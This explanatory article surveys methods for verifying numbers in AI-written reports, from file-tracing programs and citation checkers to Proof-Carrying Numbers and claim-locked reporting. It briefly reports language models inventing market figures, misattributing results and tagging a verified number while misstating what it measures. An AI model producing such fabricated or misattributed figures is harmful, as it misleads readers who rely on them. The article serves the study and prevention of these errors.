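Search engines can't index most of the text in the reports that market research firms sell. If the $3,480 report with the blank abstract contained the $4.2 billion figure, a free search would miss it. A search can also fail if the publisher used another name for the market, such as "precision beekeeping", or gave the value in euros.

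Failing to verify a number is weak evidence that it is false, even when every source file is available. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They had the agents' result files, built a strict checking program, and had people label a sample of the numbers. Of the numbers the program could not verify, an estimated 57% in one sample and 72% in another did come from the results the papers described.

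The annotators themselves traced all but six numbers to a source. Some of the six were quoted from earlier publications, and some were probably calculations the agent never saved. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not call any of them fabricated, because the files alone can't show that.

A careful search that finds nothing should still make a reader more suspicious. Vendors often publish their headline market size for free to advertise the full report, so the search would probably have found a real estimate of $4.2 billion. That is a good reason not to use the figure, but a reader who doesn't know how the sentence was produced can fairly call it only unsourced, not fabricated.

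### Several pages with one origin

A number that appears on many pages may still have only one source. Paystone and Forter both published the 72% figure for loyalty fraud, but GPTZero thinks both took it from one 2017 survey. If so, the two pages count as one source, however many other sites repeat them.

Exact agreement between vendors can be a warning. The two firms that valued all beekeeping equipment gave different figures for the same year. If two vendors both gave $4.2 billion and 14.3%, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third. Dates help to trace the copying, because a page published after an AI-written report can't be that report's source and may have taken the number from it.

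### Software that traces numbers

The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built automates steps 4 and 5. It first looks in the agent's result files for values that equal the number in the paper after rounding. It then compares the words around the number with the label of each matching value:

score = words in common ÷ √(words around the number × different words in both lists together)

Suppose the words around a figure are "sensor", "beehive", "market", "worth" and "2025", and a data file labels the same value "beehive market 2025 USD". The lists share three words and contain six different words in total, so the score is 3 ÷ √(5 × 6), or 0.55. The strict version of the program requires at least 0.12.

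Finally, the program guards against coincidence by repeating the search with ten wrong values near the real one. For $4.2 billion, these would include $4.0 billion and $4.4 billion. It certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than all ten.

Comparing words as well as numbers matters because most numbers appear somewhere in a large set of files. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that occurred 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting rather than a result, so the program didn't certify the number. The annotators agreed that it came from the wrong place.

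The table compares three methods on the same 211 numbers, of which people had judged 158 traceable and 53 not.

| Method | Untraceable numbers accepted | Traceable numbers not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the value anywhere in the files | 94% | 0% |
| Strict program | 13% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker | 36% | 5% |

The sample contains more certified numbers than a typical paper, in which the strict program would find only about a third of the traceable numbers. The program and the model make different mistakes, so combining them helps. In the part of the sample that the team had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the program certify what it can, then using a model to sort the rest for human review.

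About four in five of the untraceable numbers in these papers were real results that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment or measurement. We can infer little from this about closed-book market reports, because the model writing them has no result files to misquote.

Checkers do better when they already have the right document. *FormaFin* (2026) covers questions about covenants, the conditions in debt contracts. It turns each condition into a formula, calculates the answer and compares it with a language model's. This check caught 95.6 to 99.7% of the models' errors and wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers.

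*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that splits answers about company filings into single claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a ratio or growth rate, the system finds the inputs in the filing's tables and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of 0.5%. It missed 8.6% of the false claims and had a false alarm rate of 6.1%. When the wrong value was within 5% of the right one, such as $4.2 billion instead of $4.3 billion, it caught only 71.4% of the errors. Words such as "approximately" and "roughly", which are very common in market reports, caused about half of the false alarms.

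Guo and colleagues count both contradicted and unverifiable claims as hallucinations. This is reasonable when the source is a public filing that should contain the answer. In a market analysis, the same rule would count every figure from a paid report as a hallucination.

Inventions are also harder to catch when they don't stand out in the text. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* compares an automatic detector with human labels on 50 samples. The detector missed 1.1% of the openly invented currency amounts and 46.6% of the inventions that required it to check a magnitude against the input.

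The checkers also contain errors. After Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 kinds of error in their scoring program, the share of Claude's numbers that it judged to describe the right thing rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers had not changed. They estimated from a financial analyst's review of a sample that the corrected program still had a false-fail rate of about 20% and a false-pass rate of about 5%.

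### Finding the right page

All of those systems already had the relevant documents, but a checker for market figures has to find them first. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 real-world claims, not all of them numerical. It judged 81% correctly with no evidence, 87% with evidence that human annotators had selected, and only 38% with pages from a simple keyword search. Letting the model search a second time raised the last figure to 48%.

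Part of the drop may be proper caution, because "not enough evidence" was a possible verdict and counted as wrong if the annotators had found an answer elsewhere. Commercial search engines are also better than the keyword search in this test. But the 81% without evidence is no reason to expect similar results for obscure markets, because the model probably relied on what it had learned about well-known claims.

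*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets the tasks for a yearly fact-checking contest, describes numerical claims as harder for language models to verify than other claims. It also warns of a "numeric-truth effect", in which a number makes a statement seem more credible. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) describes a contest entry that used a small model to sort claims into true, false and conflicting. Its average F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, was 59 out of 100, but its F1 for conflicting claims was only 13. Many market sizes would probably count as conflicting, because the vendors disagree. Larger models may do better, but Pradhan and Goley found that a source with impossible statistics can also sway a model.

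### Checking whether a citation exists

GPTZero's Hallucination Check, the tool behind the EY investigation, mainly checks references. According to Shmatko and Esau's *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, the tool extracts each reference and sets aside those that nobody could look up, such as private letters. It searches for the others in GPTZero's own database, in outside bibliographic databases and on the web. It then compares the best matches with the reference by title, authors, publisher, date, web address and DOI (a permanent identifier for publications).

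Fixed rules turn these comparisons into one of five verdicts: the source exists, it exists but the reference has minor errors, it is fake, it is unknown, or the tool is unsure. The title and authors count most. A wrong year for a real article is a minor error, while a title that matches nothing makes the reference fake. A reference that consists only of a broken link also counts as fake, although the page may once have existed.

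GPTZero tested the tool on 98 difficult references, 52 of them fake. The company's published rates imply that the tool caught 49 of the fakes and wrongly flagged two of the 46 real references. It also wrongly flagged two of 419 real references from published papers. GPTZero chose both test sets, so an independent test would be more convincing. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's claim that the tool is more than 99% accurate, which is higher than the 94% of difficult fakes it caught.

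GPTZero scanned more than 4,000 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, and a member of its machine-learning team then checked every reference that the tool had flagged. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch fabricated references that the tool missed, because nobody rechecks the references that passed.

A verdict of "exists" doesn't show that the document contains the number. If a report links a made-up $900 million forecast to a real vendor's page, the reference will pass. GPTZero says the tool also matches factual claims with online sources that may support or contradict them, but the published test results cover only references.

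### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Citation checkers and fact-checkers work on text that a model has already written. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Aivin Solatorio of the World Bank proposed a check that runs when software displays the text, so that readers can see which numbers match a data source.

The software first fetches the relevant data, in which every value has an identifier. In the paper's demonstration, a user asks for the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024. The World Bank figure is 5.69201612823412%, and its identifier is 0328. The model is instructed to put each number it takes from the data inside a tag with the matching identifier. A separate program, not a language model, looks up the identifier and compares the model's number with the stored one.

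Whoever runs the system decides how closely the two must agree. There are four kinds of rule:

- The numbers must be exactly equal.
- They must be equal after rounding to a set number of decimal places.
- They must be equal after a change of scale, such as "5K" for 5,000.
- They may differ by a set margin if the text includes a word such as "about".

In the demonstration, the model wrote 5.69%, which failed the program's exact rule and received a warning. The model's number and the source value both round to 5.7%, so the number would pass a rule that allowed rounding to one decimal place. If the rule allowed rounding to a whole number, even 6% would pass, which the paper gives as an example of a misquoted figure. A sensible rule depends on how the number will be used, and Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth.

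A number without a tag stays in the text as a "bare" number, with no mark. A number whose tag fails the comparison stays with a warning. The display software adds the marks, so a model can't make a number look verified by typing a tick next to it.

The software compares the value and its unit but not the sentence around them. Suppose the data list all beekeeping equipment at $2.17 billion. A model could tag that number correctly but write that sensor-equipped beehives were worth $2.17 billion, and the software would still mark the number as verified. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest this gap is serious, since most of the failing claims they found had correct digits but the wrong meaning.

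PCN has two other gaps that affect market projections. It doesn't yet handle calculated values, so a growth rate the model worked out from two verified market sizes would remain unmarked. It also depends on the model to add the tags. Solatorio reports that the model added them with "reasonable recall" in early experiments but gives no figure.

### Claim-locked reporting

Claim-locked reporting gives the model less freedom. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method for reports on statistical results. A program turns the results of a finished analysis into a list of claims. Each claim includes its numbers, the direction of the effect, a pointer to its source and a limit on how strongly the report may state it. Rules lower that limit or remove the claim if the evidence has a known weakness. A program then writes the numbers into the report, and the language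 model adds only the connecting sentences.

In one brain-imaging study, 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between people with obesity and people of normal weight. Only eight still differed when the comparison was adjusted for body mass index. The system put both numbers into a single claim and banned the phrase "independent obesity effect", so the report could not present the 10,041 alone. For beehives, a locked claim could combine the $137 million figure with the year 2024, the words "hive monitoring services" and the name of the firm, so that the model would be unable to present the figure as the size of the sensor-hive market.

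Fan and colleagues compared this method with several others, including a hybrid template. With the template, the model chooses which values go into a set of slots and a program writes them out. The team generated reports repeatedly from the same evidence and measured how far the numbers agreed:

agreement = numbers in both reports ÷ different numbers in the two reports together

If one report contains 4.2, 10.7 and 14.3 and another contains 4.2, 10.7 and 12.4, they share two of four distinct numbers, so the agreement is 50%.

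| Method | Agreement, brain-imaging reports | Agreement, clinical-trial reports | Trial reports with unsupported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely from the evidence | 32.3% | 74.7% | 5.9% |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 79.5% | 2.5% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 100% | 0% |

The hybrid template still produced unsupported results in 20 of its 800 outputs. The model filled the template's slots, sometimes with results that were not in the evidence, and the program wrote out whatever the slots contained. A business that asks a model to fill in a spreadsheet of market sizes is using much the same arrangement, and the spreadsheet's layout does not prevent such errors.

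Agreement near 100% is unsurprising when a program writes the numbers, so the improvement over the template is more informative than the 98.5% itself. The size of that improvement is uncertain for the brain-imaging reports because there were only 20 per method. The 95% confidence interval for the 37.4-point gain runs from about 15 to 60 points.

Reports can agree with each other and still be wrong, because claim-locked reporting repeats any mistake in the original analysis in every report. The team therefore had a person check 120 trial reports per method for results stated in the wrong direction, such as an increase described as a decrease. Claim-locked reporting produced none, while the other methods reversed between 5.6% and 14.3% of the results whose direction was clear. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because its list of claims already contained the correct direction.

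Asking a second model pass to correct the draft produced the lowest agreement of all on the brain-imaging reports, 15.2%, because the rewriting introduced further numbers. An automatic score for factual accuracy was also unreliable. A report that had reversed a drug's effect received full marks because it reused numbers from the evidence, while a correct report that expressed an increase as a change from 2.77 to 5.76 received none.

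### When nobody has supplied data

PCN and claim-locked reporting both start from existing data. If a user asks for an analysis of the sensor-beehive market without attaching data, and the software has none on that market, there is nothing to match. PCN would still display an invented $4.2 billion without a mark, and readers would have to know what the missing mark means. Claim-locked reporting would have no claims to print.

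When the source data is missing, the correct output is a blank, a labelled estimate or a request for data. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes an assistant for engineers whose language model takes every result from separate, validated models and records each calculation. If it has no tool for a question, it asks the engineer for the missing inputs.

A market-analysis tool could likewise ask how many hives there are, what share get a new sensor each year and what a sensor costs, then report the result as an estimate based on the user's own assumptions. It should keep those assumptions next to the estimate, because a reader who copies only the number into a slide leaves it without a source.

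The tool would also have to record who supplied each input. If someone typed the invented $4.2 billion into its data table, PCN would mark the number as verified, and claim-locked reporting would print it the same way in every report.
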